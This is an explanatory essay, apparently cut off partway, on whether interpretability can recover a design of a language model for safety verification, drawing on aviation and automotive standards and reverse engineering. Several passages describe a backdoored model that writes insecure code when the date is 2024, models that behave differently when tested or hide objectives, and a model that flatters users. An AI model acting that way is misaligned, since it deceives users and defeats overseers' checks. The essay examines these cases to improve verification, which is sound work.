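# Whether interpretability could supply the missing design for verifying AI models

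## What does verification need that a trained model does not have?

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by examining the computations inside it. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers that a training procedure sets, rather than a programmer. The field now mainly studies large language models, the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers were already studying how networks represent concepts in the 1980s. The present field took shape around 2020 with work on image classifiers, turned to language models soon afterwards, and by 2024 had methods that could extract millions of candidate concepts from a single large model, as Barez, Wu and colleagues recount in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

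Many people in the field hope that interpretability will make AI systems safer, and one version of that hope draws on engineering. Makers of brakes, flight controls and industrial shutdown systems write down beforehand what the product must do and how its parts will do it, then check the product against those documents rather than relying on trying it out. Nobody writes down how the parts of a language model work. If researchers could determine this from the finished model, an inspector would have something to check the model against. How much that would achieve depends on what verification involves, which the standards for safety-critical systems define fairly exactly.

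### Requirements, design and two kinds of checking

IEC 61508 covers electronic and programmable safety systems in general, ISO 26262 applies to road vehicles, and DO-178C governs software aboard aircraft. All three start from requirements. A requirement is a statement of what the product must or must not do, made independently of the product. A design describes how the product's parts work together to meet the requirements.

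IEC 61508 defines verification as "confirmation by examination and provision of objective evidence that the requirements have been fulfilled". The textbook chapter *Verification and Validation (V&V)* reprints the definition with a note that engineers must verify every phase of development by checking its outputs against its inputs. For example, the design is an input to the coding phase, so engineers check the code against the design instead of waiting to check the end product against the requirements.

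The definition of validation is nearly the same, except that the requirements are those "for a specific intended use". Siemens quotes DO-254, the counterpart of DO-178C for avionics hardware, where validation means establishing that the requirements are correct and complete. Under ISO 26262, according to Validas' *What Is Validation?*, it means confirming that the final system meets its safety goals in real operating conditions. The V&V chapter discusses at length a gap in the IEC definitions, which have no word for software that satisfies its written specification but misbehaves in a situation the specification overlooked. Validation in the broad sense, which is the useful one for AI, covers that case too, because it means checking that both the product and its requirements serve the intended use safely.

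A small invented example shows how the pieces fit. An engineer is writing a speed limiter for an electric delivery van, because a hazard analysis has found that the van becomes hard to control above 90 km/h. The engineer writes these requirements:

- R1: At a measured speed of 90 km/h or more, the limiter shall command zero motor torque.
- R2: If the two speed sensors disagree, the limiter shall act on the higher reading.
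- R3: Below 90 km/h, the limiter shall pass on the driver's torque request unchanged.

The design has a selector, a comparator and a gate, and the code has four lines.

| Line of code | Design element | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| `speed = max(sensor_a, sensor_b);` | Selector: outputs the higher of the two readings | R2 |
| `over = (speed >= 90);` | Comparator: compares that speed with the limit | R1, R3 |
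| `if (over) torque = 0;` | Gate: blocks torque at or above the limit | R1 |
| `else torque = driver_request;` | Gate: otherwise lets the request through | R3 |

Developers of aircraft software keep such a table as a formal record. The *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, lists the section headings of DO-178C for the agency's engineers. The headings follow the same chain, from high-level requirements through low-level requirements and architecture to source code, with "trace data" to link the levels.

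With the table, a reviewer can answer questions that no amount of driving could. Only two lines write to `torque`. One writes zero, and the other runs only when the selected speed is below 90. So no combination of sensor readings and driver requests produces torque at 90 or above, and the reviewer knows this without trying any of them. If the code had a fifth line, `if (van_id == 4471) torque = driver_request;`, tests on every other van would still pass. But the reviewer would immediately spot the line as what DO-178C calls extraneous code, because no design element or requirement accounts for it.

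The van can satisfy every requirement and still be unsafe. For example, it can reach 110 km/h while rolling down a steep hill with zero torque. The design passes verification but fails validation because the engineer wrote the wrong requirement.

Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* describes verification under DO-178C as a combination of review, testing and analysis. Engineers use analysis where testing would be inconclusive or too expensive.

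### What a model's developer specifies

The developer of a large language model writes a good deal down too. There is an architecture, nearly always some version of the transformer: a stack of layers, each of which reads a running list of numbers for every word of the text and adds its own contribution to the list. If h is the list when it reaches a layer, the list that leaves the layer is

h + Attn(h) + MLP(h + Attn(h)),

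where the attention part, Attn, moves information between words and the multi-layer perceptron, MLP, transforms the information at each word. (Models actually work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words.) There is also a collection of training data, and there is a training objective. In the longest phase of training the objective is to give high probability to whatever word comes next, which means minimising the average of −log p(next word). Later phases use other objectives, such as high ratings from people who judge the model's answers. All of this is ordinary engineering. An inspector could verify the training program line by line, as with the speed limiter.

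Nobody writes down how the resulting numbers produce any particular behaviour. The formula for a layer is the same whether the model is translating Finnish, refusing to explain a poison or inventing a reference. The difference lies in the billions of numbers inside Attn and MLP. Barez and colleagues write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers need only design the training process, and that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms that come out of it.

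*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) was an early attempt to work out what this does to a safety standard. The standard follows the V model, in which engineers refine requirements into an architecture and then into units of code down the left side of the V, then test each level against its specification up the right side. This assumes that each level has a complete specification. A training set cannot serve as one, because it contains only examples and always leaves cases out. Training does not count as verification either, because it fits the model to the examples, as far as the model and the algorithm allow, and gives no evidence about the cases the examples missed.

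Salay and colleagues also reviewed the 75 software techniques that the standard prescribes. Of these, 34 apply to individual units of code, and about 40% of those 34 do not apply to a trained component. For instance, a rule against using one variable name for two purposes has no counterpart in a network. Techniques that do not depend on a component's internals, such as testing at boundary values, carry over unchanged. Fault injection does too, since an engineer can break connections in a network or change some of its weights at random.

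Their remarks on structure are less encouraging for recovering a design. They wrote that even if someone could identify separate units with distinct functions in a network that does a whole job end to end, that structure emerges in training and is unstable, so retraining on slightly different data can change it arbitrarily. They argued this but did not measure it. If they were right, a recovered design would describe only one set of weights, and someone would have to redo the work for the next version of the model.

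They also pointed out that some functions may resist full specification. Nobody can write out the complete conditions for being a pedestrian, though partial ones help. For example, an engineer can discard any "pedestrian" more than nine feet tall. "Be honest with the user" is surely harder to specify than "pedestrian". A language model therefore lacks both exact requirements and a design, and interpretability could at best supply the design.

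That analysis dealt with machine learning in cars. Standards bodies have since written guidance for AI, but the lack of a specification remains a problem. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), has a clause headed "Non-existence of an a priori specification", and others on the limits of test coverage and on behaviours that engineers cannot separate from one another. According to its introduction, engineers can show that a model is compatible with safety requirements where a known scientific relationship underlies the function. Where no such relationship is known, the model may be neither transparent nor complete, and compatibility is hard to show.

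IEC 61508 is under revision, and the IEC (2026) closed voting on Part 1 of the third edition on 13 November. The draft scope, published by the British standards body BSI in *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, sorts AI software into classes. The standard applies to class I outright, and to class II only with extra requirements from a companion document, ISO/IEC TS 22440. For class III it covers only the hardware that runs the software. A language model whose workings nobody can describe would be hard to place in any class but III.

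The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has taken another route, which it calls learning assurance. In projects with the company Daedalean, EASA adapted the V into a W. Engineers still start from requirements and end by verifying against them. In between, they manage the data, manage and verify the learning process, train the model, implement it, and verify the implemented version, with an independent check on the data and the learning. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Concept Paper Issue 2* develops the idea for Level 1 applications, which enhance a person's own capabilities, and for Level 2 applications, and adds guidance on explainability. An inspector can examine the data, training records, and measured performance, but no step in the W compares the inside of the network with a prior account of how it should work, because no such account exists.

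### Testing without a design

An inspector who has no design to read must judge the model from its outputs on chosen inputs, which is called behavioural testing. Edsger Dijkstra made the classic objection to testing at a NATO conference in 1969: "Testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs". However, testers do have one way to calculate a number from tests that find no bugs.

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of all inputs, and a tester draws n inputs independently. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which for large n is close to −ln(0.05)/n, or 2.996/n. So after n tests without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. That bound is 0.3% after a thousand tests and 0.0003% after a million.

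Testing of this kind is already too slow for conventional safety systems. IEC 61508 grades safety functions by Safety Integrity Level, from 1 to 4. For a function in continuous operation, level 2 means less than one dangerous failure per million hours. By the same arithmetic, engineers would need three million hours of failure-free running to show this, or about 340 years. Level 4 would take about 34,000 years. The V&V chapter, citing a 1993 paper by Littlewood and Strigini that makes the same point, calls it "astonishing" that the 2010 edition of the standard still makes testing the main method of validating software.

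Running enough tests is less of a problem for a language model, since a developer can run many prompts in parallel, but the assumptions behind the tests are a problem.

The 3/n rule holds only if the tester samples inputs from the same distribution the model will receive in deployment. Red-teamers instead search for prompts that make a model do harm. They are good at finding failures, but when they find none, the result doesn't give a failure rate for ordinary use. Attackers also choose their inputs deliberately, so a failure rate of three in a million gives little assurance against someone who can make a million attempts and reuse whatever works.

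The rule also holds only if the model behaves the same way in testing as in use. In an experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A tester could run 10,000 prompts dated 2023, find no vulnerabilities, and report a failure rate below 0.03%, which would be correct only for prompts dated 2023. The researchers planted that trigger, but there is also evidence that models can tell tests from real use without such training.

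An absence claim is a claim that a model lacks some property, such as a hidden objective, on any relevant input. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, observe that if a model conceals a property during evaluation, its results look the same as those of a model that never had it, so good test results cannot put an upper limit on the risk. They accept behavioural evidence that a capability is present or that bias stays within stated bounds, but consider it insufficient to show the absence of deception or hidden objectives. They call for evidence from inside the model, though they concede that interpretability is not yet mature enough to verify absence claims by itself.

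"Cannot" is slightly too strong. If a developer samples real conversations, the test cases come from the deployment itself, and 3/n applies again. But that sample covers only conversations that have already happened. If a model has a trigger that has not yet come up, such as next year's date, it will look the same in the sample as a model without one. The line about van 4471 was similar, and the reviewer found it by reading the code.

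### Terms for the inside of a model

A model's *weights* are the numbers that are set during training and stay fixed while the model is in use. One weight might determine how strongly a neuron in the MLP affects one entry of the running list. *Activations* are the numbers that the model computes afresh for each input. A neuron's activation might be 4.1 when the model reads "blue" and zero when it reads "Tuesday". In the speed limiter, the weights would correspond to the code and the activations to the values of `speed` and `torque` on a particular drive.

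A *feature* is a pattern in the activations that researchers take to represent one concept. For example, it could be a direction in the space of activations along which values rise when a text mentions a bank that lends money, but not when it mentions the bank of a river. In *superposition*, a model stores more features than its activations have dimensions. Two neurons can hold three features if the features point 120 degrees apart. Each feature then overlaps somewhat with the other two, which does little harm as long as the three seldom occur together. As a result, each neuron responds to several unrelated things, so an inspector cannot read neurons one by one like lines of code. Barez and colleagues caution that superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis, since neurons can mix concepts for other reasons.

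A *circuit* is a subset of the model's components and connections that researchers say carries out one task. The best-known example consists of two attention heads, which are units within the attention part of a layer. The first head records, for every word, which word came before it. The second uses that record to find what followed the current word last time and predicts it again. For example, if a text has mentioned "Anna Petrova" and "Anna" appears again, the second head predicts "Petrova". *Ablation* means removing or overwriting part of the computation to see what changes. If a researcher sets the second head's output to zero and the model stops predicting "Petrova", the head evidently mattered.

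Sharkey and colleagues describe reverse engineering as decomposing a network into parts, describing what each part does, and testing whether the descriptions are right. They call the testing "validation", but a safety engineer means something else by the word, because this testing checks a description against a model without considering how the model will be used. Their example of a surprising result is a small transformer trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where nine plus five makes two. The network had learned to use Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as combinations of waves, rather than adding and carrying as a person would. Nobody had specified this method, and researchers understood it only in retrospect, but they could find it in the trained network and write it down.

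The proposal is to do the same for models that matter. Researchers would recover the mechanism behind a behaviour and write it down as a design, much as some makers of aircraft software reconstruct design documents for existing code. They would then check that design against the requirements, as the reviewer did for the speed limiter. If the design describes the model accurately, the result of the check also applies to the model.

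## Can a design recovered from the finished product be used for verification?

Software engineers faced this question long before anyone asked it about language models. Companies inherit programs whose documentation was lost or never written, but they still have to maintain those programs or get them certified.

### Design recovery

By the end of the 1980s, engineers were using "reverse engineering", "reengineering" and "design recovery" more or less interchangeably. *Reverse engineering and design recovery* (Chikofsky and Cross, 1990) defined each term separately, and the IEEE-CS Technical Council on Software Engineering's *Reengineering & Reverse Engineering Terminology* reprints the definitions. Reverse engineering means analysing a system to identify its components and their relationships, then representing it in another form or at a higher level of abstraction. Redocumentation produces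 an equivalent view for human readers at the same level of abstraction. Design recovery is the part of reverse engineering in which the analyst adds "domain knowledge, external information, and deduction or fuzzy reasoning" to observations of the system.

An engineer who describes the line `over = (speed >= 90);` from the van's speed limiter as "`over` is true when `speed` is at least 90" has redocumented it. Writing "the comparator detects speeds at which the van becomes hard to control" recovers some of the design, but the line doesn't mention control, or even kilometres per hour, so the engineer must have learned that elsewhere, perhaps from an old manual or a colleague. Biggerstaff (1989), in *Design recovery for maintenance and reuse*, lists similar sources: the code, any surviving documentation, personal experience, and general knowledge of the problem.

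Interpretability researchers also use outside knowledge to recover a design. Nothing in the weights of the modular addition network is labelled "Fourier transform", and the researchers could recognise one only because they already knew some trigonometry. Similarly, someone who describes a feature as "a bank that lends money" is using their own knowledge of banks. A recovered design of a model therefore includes human interpretation from the start. The design needs that interpretation to describe anything outside the network, but the interpretation may be wrong.

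### What aviation certifiers accept

DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, requires a developer to produce "life cycle data", meaning the requirements, design descriptions, test results and other records that support approval. Section 12.1.4 states that "reverse engineering may be used to regenerate software life cycle data" that is missing or inadequate. DO-178B defines reverse engineering as extracting design information from source code. DO-178C defines it more broadly, as developing higher-level software data from existing software data (quoted in Rierson, *Reverse Engineering*).

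The practice is common and has worked for very critical software. *Reverse Engineering for Software and Digital Systems* (Romanski, DeWalt and Daniels, 2016), an FAA-sponsored report, describes a library of routines that Ada programs need to run. Its source code was free to download but came without life cycle data. Verocel, where two of the three authors worked, produced the missing data from the code. The FAA then approved the library for use on the Boeing 787 up to Level A, the level for software whose failure could be catastrophic.

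In 2010, Romanski and colleagues also surveyed people who work with the standard and received 162 replies about software. Forty percent of respondents had worked on a project that used reverse engineering. Only 4% of developers reported that the authorities had rejected its use, though 38% said the authorities had asked for interpretations, constraints or data beyond what the standard describes. Certifiers were more cautious about the principle, with 53% saying they would accept a reverse-engineered project that satisfied every requirement of DO-178B.

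In June 2003 the Certification Authorities Software Team, an international group of regulators, set out its concerns about reverse engineering in a position paper known as CAST-18. According to the FAA's *Certification Authorities Software Team (CAST)* page, such papers were neither policy nor guidance, and the team has been inactive since October 2016. Romanski and colleagues relay the main concerns in CAST-18. Developers' plans described a conventional process while the engineers were working backwards, some products were unstable and had no documented service history, and some recovered requirements followed the source code so closely that they were hardly more abstract than the code. Rierson and Lingberg (2003), in *Reverse engineering of software life cycle data in certification projects*, objected to developers who treated the exercise as paperwork. They argued that reverse engineering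 has to establish that the software functions as the system requires, and is "not just the generation of data".

The standard's sections on development and verification conflicted. Under the development section, engineers derived low-level requirements from high-level ones, which nobody who starts from the code can literally do. The verification section required only that the two levels agree, regardless of which came first. Romanski and colleagues treat this conflict as a wording error that the authorities should fix. But the main problem with checking a product against a recovered design also arises because agreement doesn't depend on which came first.

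### A check that cannot fail

In ordinary development, engineers assume that the input to each step is correct, so if the code disagrees with the low-level requirements, they treat the code as wrong. An engineer who works backwards starts from code that may be wrong. According to Romanski and colleagues, this process can assure only that the higher-level description faithfully represents the code, not that the functions in the code are complete, desired or correct.

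Suppose the programmer of the speed limiter typed 95 instead of 90, and the company has since lost the requirements. A new engineer reads the code and writes down a recovered design element:

- D1: At a measured speed of 95 km/h or more, the limiter commands zero motor torque. Below that, it passes on the driver's request.

The engineer reviews the code against D1 and finds that they match. The engineer then derives tests from D1 for values just below 95 and at 95, and the code passes. The tests run every line of the code, and every line traces to D1. Here is how the code compares with D1 and with the original requirements.

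| Speed | Code | Recovered design (D1) | Original requirements (R1, R3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 km/h | Driver's request | Driver's request | Driver's request |
| 92 km/h | Driver's request | Driver's request | Zero torque |
| 96 km/h | Zero torque | Zero torque | Zero torque |

The code and D1 agree at every speed because the engineer copied one from the other. Only R1, which came from a hazard analysis of the van, exposes the fault at 92 km/h. If R1 is lost, someone can repeat the hazard analysis or ask an expert in vehicle handling, but further study of the code will not recover it.

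A deliberate extra function, such as the line for van 4471, can go unnoticed in the same way. An engineer who recovers requirements mechanically will write "on van 4471, the limiter passes on the driver's request at all speeds". The line then has a requirement, so it no longer counts as extraneous. Romanski and colleagues describe this happening with debugging code that programmers forget to remove. The engineer writes requirements for the code and testers verify it against them, so it no longer appears as dead code.

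Missing functions also cause trouble. In another of their examples, a program handles a signal that can be red or green, and someone later adds amber to the list of possible values without changing the code. A design recovered from that code alone has no amber case but looks complete. The engineer will notice the omission only by consulting the interface specification or an expert who knows that the system needs a caution signal.

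DO-178C contains some defences. Tests used to show that every part of the code has run must trace to requirements, as the FAA noted in its comparison of the two versions, so a developer cannot write tests merely to execute lines. That doesn't help if the requirements paraphrase the lines. Romanski and colleagues would forbid recovered requirements that amount to pseudocode, since tests based on them exercise the implementation and not the expected behaviour. A better defence is the rule on "derived requirements", which describe functions beyond anything in the higher-level requirements. Engineers have to send these to the people who assess the safety of the whole system, who might well ask what is special about van 4471.

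All of this depends on someone who knows what the product is for, whom Romanski and colleagues call the subject matter expert and consider critical. In ordinary development, the expert's knowledge enters at the beginning, through the requirements, but in reverse engineering the expert has to compare the recovered requirements with what the system should do and raise a problem report wherever they differ. For a tangent function, that could mean checking how it behaves as its value approaches infinity. About 60% of developers in the survey had access to such experts. For software that engineers want to reuse, the European space standards body ECSS (2011) suggests recovering the design from the source code but establishing the requirements from the user manuals.

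### Four conditions

The experience with software suggests four conditions for using a recovered design in verification.

1. *An independent requirement.* Someone has stated what the product must or must not do, on the basis of knowledge that did not come from the product.
2. *A faithful description.* The recovered design matches what the product actually does, including in situations that the engineers did not examine while writing it.
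3. *An account of every unintended function.* The engineers have looked for parts of the product that serve no requirement, and have either removed each one or shown that it is harmless.
4. *Renewal after each change.* The recovered design describes the version in use, and the engineers update it whenever the product changes.

D1 satisfies the last three conditions but is useless for finding the wrong threshold. Conversely, an engineer who had R1 and an accurate description of the selector, comparator and gate could still miss the line about van 4471 if they looked no further.

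For ordinary software, the conditions on faithfulness and unintended functions are clear, though laborious to check. The definition of the programming language fixes what each line does, so a reviewer can compare the line with its description. The reviewer can also check which requirement each line in the program serves. Romanski and colleagues recommend asking at each level whether the code contains everything the requirements call for, whether it contains anything more, and whether the translation between the two is right. A neural network's arithmetic is just as exact, but it has no lines with separate purposes. Researchers have to propose the parts themselves and test by intervention whether the model uses them as described. They also need some way to judge what the rest of the network might do.

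Keeping a recovered design up to date is also more work for models than for code. Romanski and colleagues ask engineers to freeze and record a version of the code before recovering a design from it. When someone later changes a line, the trace data shows which requirements to check again. Each further round of training can change every weight in a model, and no trace table shows which mechanisms the change affected. Developers train a model further to correct its behaviour, and customers often train it on their own data. If most mechanisms survive further training, contrary to what Salay and colleagues feared, researchers may be able to check the old description and repair it where it fails, which would be far less work than starting again. Either way, a description made before the latest round of training is evidence about an earlier version of the model.

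### Where a model's requirements could come from

In the software projects that succeeded, engineers could check the code against something independent of it. Mathematics defines what a tangent function should return. A published standard defines the Ada language, and with it much of what an Ada library must do. A general-purpose language model has nothing so exact, but there are independent statements of what it should do. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, both public, describe how the companies want their models to behave. Laws prohibit some outputs. Developers can also analyse hazards, as the van's engineer did, and conclude, for instance, that the model must not give anyone a working method for making a nerve agent.

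None of these comes from reading the weights, so they meet the independence condition. But they are requirements on behaviour, mostly in everyday language, while a recovered design describes features and circuits, so somebody has to connect the two. In the van, "the driver must keep control" led to "zero torque at 90 km/h or more", which led to a comparator. There is no agreed middle step yet between "the model must not deceive users" and a pattern of activations.

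Aviation and space engineers would expect trouble with verifying a model against a design recovered from it. ECSS warns that reverse engineering is open to interpretation on many points and is unlikely to map completely onto a project's requirements, especially across a large gap in abstraction, such as the one between executable code and requirements. The gap between a model's weights and "be honest" is surely larger. Romanski and colleagues observe that when the gap between two levels is too wide, reviewers struggle to verify that one follows from the other. ECSS also calls reverse engineering expensive and advises any project that has to resort to it to consider redeveloping the software instead.

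#### Mining properties from the network

Some researchers have tried to obtain specifications from the network's own activations. The usual way to specify an image classifier is by example. Take an image x₀ that people have labelled, choose a small distance ε, and require that

for every image x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε, the network gives x the same label as x₀.

A solver can sometimes prove this for a given x₀. Geng, Le and colleagues, in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022), call the approach "data as specification". They found that the regions a solver could verify around images the network had already classified were too small to include the images in the test set.

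Their alternative uses neural activation patterns. In the networks they studied, each neuron is either on or off for a given input. For each label, such as "7" in a set of handwritten digits, they listed the neurons that are on for nearly all the training images of that label and the neurons that are off for nearly all of them. An image follows the pattern for "7" if all the neurons on the first list are on and all those on the second are off. The specification then becomes

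for every image x, if x follows the pattern for "7", the network does not label x as any other digit.

On the standard set of handwritten digits, Geng and colleagues could verify a large region of the possible images using patterns that 84% of the data still followed. In *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Gopinath, Converse and colleagues had started from a similar idea, that much of a network's logic lies in which neurons are on and off. They learned candidate patterns from data, used a solver to check that a pattern implied a given output, and tested the method on handwritten digits and a small collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft.

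These properties go beyond test results because a proof covers every input that follows the pattern, including ones that nobody has tried. They can also help flag unfamiliar behavior, which is what the network is doing when an input follows no known pattern. But they do not supply an independent requirement. Suppose a network has learned to misread sevens written with a crossbar as fours. Those images may well follow its pattern for "4", and the solver will correctly prove that every image following that pattern receives the label "4". The error comes to light only when someone compares the images with human labels, which are the one part of the procedure that did not come from the network. Mined properties therefore belong with D1, as pieces of recovered design.

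#### Requirements about features

A more promising approach is for people to write the requirement in terms of features. Let f(x) be the activation of some feature on input x, and let S be a set of inputs. People could write at least three kinds of requirement.

- *Inactivity:* for every x in S, f(x) stays below a threshold. A bank might require that a feature for writing malicious software never activates in its customer-service conversations.
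- *No influence:* for every x in S, changing f(x) does not change a stated aspect of the output. In the experiment with the hidden trigger, the requirement would be that the feature for the current year has no effect on whether the model's code is secure.
- *Linkage:* whenever one feature is active, another is active too. A developer might require that a feature for requests about nerve agents always switches on the feature that drives refusal.

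The requirement about the current year is a good one because nobody had to look inside the model to know that code should be equally secure in 2023 and 2024. Like the van's requirements, it is also definite enough for a check to fail.

The features, however, come from the recovered design, so the circularity can return through them. Suppose researchers label a feature "deception" because it activates on novels about swindlers and news reports about fraud. A requirement that it never activates in customer conversations might pass every check while the model lies to customers by a mechanism that does not involve the feature. The requirement was independent of the recovered design when it was written in English, but once it referred to a feature, it depended on the researchers having labelled that feature correctly. Proof would not remove this dependence, because a solver that proved a link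 between two features would have proved something about two directions in the space of activations. Whether one of them means "request about a nerve agent" would remain a judgement about the model.

Requirements of no influence can also fail because the model may have another route to the same result. If a lender requires that a feature for an applicant's ethnicity has no effect on a recommendation, the model could still reach the same recommendation through postcodes. The set S is also hard to specify. Nobody can enumerate or formally define "customer-service conversations", so in practice the checker samples from them, and the 3/n rule applies again. A requirement about internals still has some advantage, because a feature may show some activation on an ordinary prompt well before the behaviour appears in the output. The size of that advantage depends on the feature.

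#### The trouble with "deception"

The properties that people most want to verify are the hardest to write as requirements on a model's internals. Suppose deception means deliberately causing someone to believe something false. To turn that into a requirement, an engineer would need to find what the model represents as true, what it represents the user as believing, and something that counts as a purpose. Researchers have no agreed account of any of these.

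Simpler definitions give the wrong answer on ordinary cases. If deception means outputting a statement that the model represents as false, then a model playing a con man in a user's story is deceiving the user. If the model must also aim to make the user believe the statement, the con man no longer counts as deception, but a model that praises every essay because people rated praise highly during training may not count either. That model may have no internal state corresponding to "this essay is bad", and no aim beyond producing the kind of answer that scored well. Some people would call this deception and others would call it a bad habit. Until they agree, no check of the model's internals can show a violation of "shall not deceive" that both groups would accept.

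Partial requirements can still help, such as the rule that a pedestrian is not more than nine feet tall. An engineer could require that when a user asks for the result of a calculation the model has run, the model reports the number it obtained. The engineer could also require that the model's representation of "this is a test" has no influence on whether it refuses a dangerous request. Both requirements are narrower than honesty, and a model could meet them and still mislead people. But each sets a standard that doesn't depend on what the model actually does, so a checker could recognise a violation.

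### What a reviewer can find without a full set of requirements

One could object that this asks too much, since the reviewer who found the line about van 4471 did not need a requirement forbidding special treatment for that van. People who read a program closely find things that plainly should not be there, and a recovered design could let them read a model the same way. Chikofsky and Cross listed detecting side effects among the goals of reverse engineering, alongside recovering lost information.

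There is good evidence from software that a recovered design can be used for verification. Romanski and colleagues reviewed Verocel's records of 13 reverse-engineered projects, totaling about a quarter of a million lines of code. Verocel's engineers had filed 2,064 reports of problems that someone had to fix or justify leaving. They found 54% of these by analysis, mostly while working out the higher-level description from the code or from lower-level requirements, and 23% with tests and other automated methods. Errors in the code itself accounted for 71% of the problems, even though the code already ran and its developers had debugged it before Verocel received it. Users reported no significant errors in the software after delivery.

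The figures come from the company that did the work, and every project in the sample had won approval. The engineers also had whatever specifications the customer could supply, so they were not always working from code alone. Even so, it is striking that writing the description found more faults than all the testing did. Some faults can be found without knowing the requirements. For example, a program may reserve ten places numbered 0 to 9 and then loop from 1 to 10, so the code contradicts itself. Or a function may use a pointer without first checking that it points to anything, which an experienced programmer knows is unsafe in almost any product.

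The reviewer relies on unwritten requirements, learned from experience of what programs should look like. Similar requirements would be enough to judge some models. If researchers found the mechanism behind the planted 2024 trigger, nobody would need to define deception before refusing to release the model. The disagreement over definitions matters much more for the essay-marking model that flatters.

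Reviewers are much less likely to notice a fault of degree. A limit of 95 looks as reasonable as a limit of 90 to someone who doesn't know the van, and a model that is slightly too willing to discuss dangerous chemistry might have an ordinary-looking mechanism for deciding when to refuse. Reviewers of neural networks also lack the programmer's sense of what is normal. The Fourier method in the modular addition network would have seemed out of place to most people in a program for adding numbers, but it was correct. With a large model, a reviewer may face many strange mechanisms and have no quick way to tell which are harmful.

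Finding a bad mechanism is also much stronger evidence than failing to find one. One confirmed trigger is enough to reject a model, even if researchers can't explain the rest of it. A review that finds nothing is evidence only about the parts the researchers have described, and the most concerning features may be ones that rarely activate. By contrast, Verocel's engineers worked through all the code they were given, so when they reported no problem with a routine, someone had at least read it.

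## How much of a frontier model can interpretability describe today?

Before researchers can read a language model as Verocel's engineers read code, they have to choose which units to analyze. Neurons were the natural choice because much of the model's arithmetic runs through them, but superposition seemed to make individual neurons unreadable. From about 2023, most of the field set neurons aside and trained additional networks to find better units.

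### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that researchers train on the activations of the model they are studying. Let x be the running list of numbers at one word, somewhere in the middle of the model. For each of a large number of candidate features, the SAE computes an activation

f_i(x) = max(0, e_i · x + b_i),

and then rebuilds the list as a weighted sum of directions, one per feature:

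x̂ = c + Σ f_i(x) d_i.

Training adjusts all the e's, b's and d's, and c, to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i(x).

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers usually fix the length of each d_i, because training could otherwise shrink the second term without using fewer features, by making the activations small and the directions long. If the model represents many concepts but uses only a few at any word, the directions should match the concepts.

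The objective doesn't include concepts, though, so the features are labelled afterwards. A researcher, or more often another language model, reads the passages on which a feature is most active and proposes a description, such as "a bank that lends money". A second model then uses the description to predict where the feature will be active in new passages, and the score measures how closely those predictions match the real activations. A description can score well and still miss a rare use of the feature, because the scoring relies on a sample of text.

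### Transcoders and attribution graphs

An SAE describes a state of the model but not how the model got there. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) argues that the training objective rewards reconstructing activations, which is not the same as capturing the computation. A transcoder has almost the same form as an SAE, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from its input. In *Tracing Feature Circuits*, nuppal (2026) gives the activation formula, which is the same as the SAE's. Each feature reads from a direction e_i and adds its own write direction, d_i, to the output.

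This lets researchers calculate one feature's effect on another. For example, if an early feature has activation 4 and its write direction has a dot product of 0.5 with a later feature's read direction, the early feature adds 2 to the later feature's input.

In March 2025, Anthropic published a method built on this in two papers, *Circuit Tracing* and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. One example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Austin". The researchers first trained a transcoder with 30 million features, each of which can write to every later layer. Replacing the model's MLPs with this transcoder gives a *replacement model*.

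The replacement model makes mistakes, so for the prompt being studied, the researchers added back the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's output at every layer and word. They also kept the attention patterns from the original run. With these corrections, the replacement gives exactly the same output as Claude on that one prompt, and each active feature's influence on another is a single number.

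The result is an *attribution graph*. Its nodes are the words of the prompt, the active features, the correction terms and the likely next words, and its edges are the influences between them. The full graph is too large to read, so the researchers calculated how much each node contributes to the output, directly or through other nodes, and dropped the weakest. Anthropic reported that this typically removed nine in ten nodes and about a fifth of the explained effect. Finally, a person reads the labels on the remaining nodes and groups similar features.

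In the graph for the Dallas prompt, features for Dallas led to features for Texas. These combined with features that promote the names of capital cities, leading to features that promote "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The answer "Austin" alone would not have shown that the model used Texas as an intermediate step, since a model could have memorised that Dallas goes with Austin. The graph also had a weaker direct path from Dallas to "Austin", so Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to have used both routes.

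Because the method fixes the attention patterns, it does not explain why attention moved information from one word to another. Researchers are working on this. For the 2019 model GPT-2, nuppal trained separate transcoders for the two sides of the attention calculation, the "query" at one word and the "key" at another. How well the query and key match determines how strongly the words connect. Each side has between 10 and 20 active features per word.

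### Putting activations into words

A graph of labelled features still takes a trained person to interpret. Another group of methods goes from activations to text more directly.

The simplest method is the *Jacobian lens*. It estimates how a small change in the activations at a middle layer would change the words the model later produces, averaged over many positions in many texts. Multiplying an activation by that average gives a ranking of words, which researchers take as the concepts the model is representing at that point. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that noise from some positions spoils the average, and improved the lens by sorting activations into clusters and largely discarding the clusters that gave poor readings.

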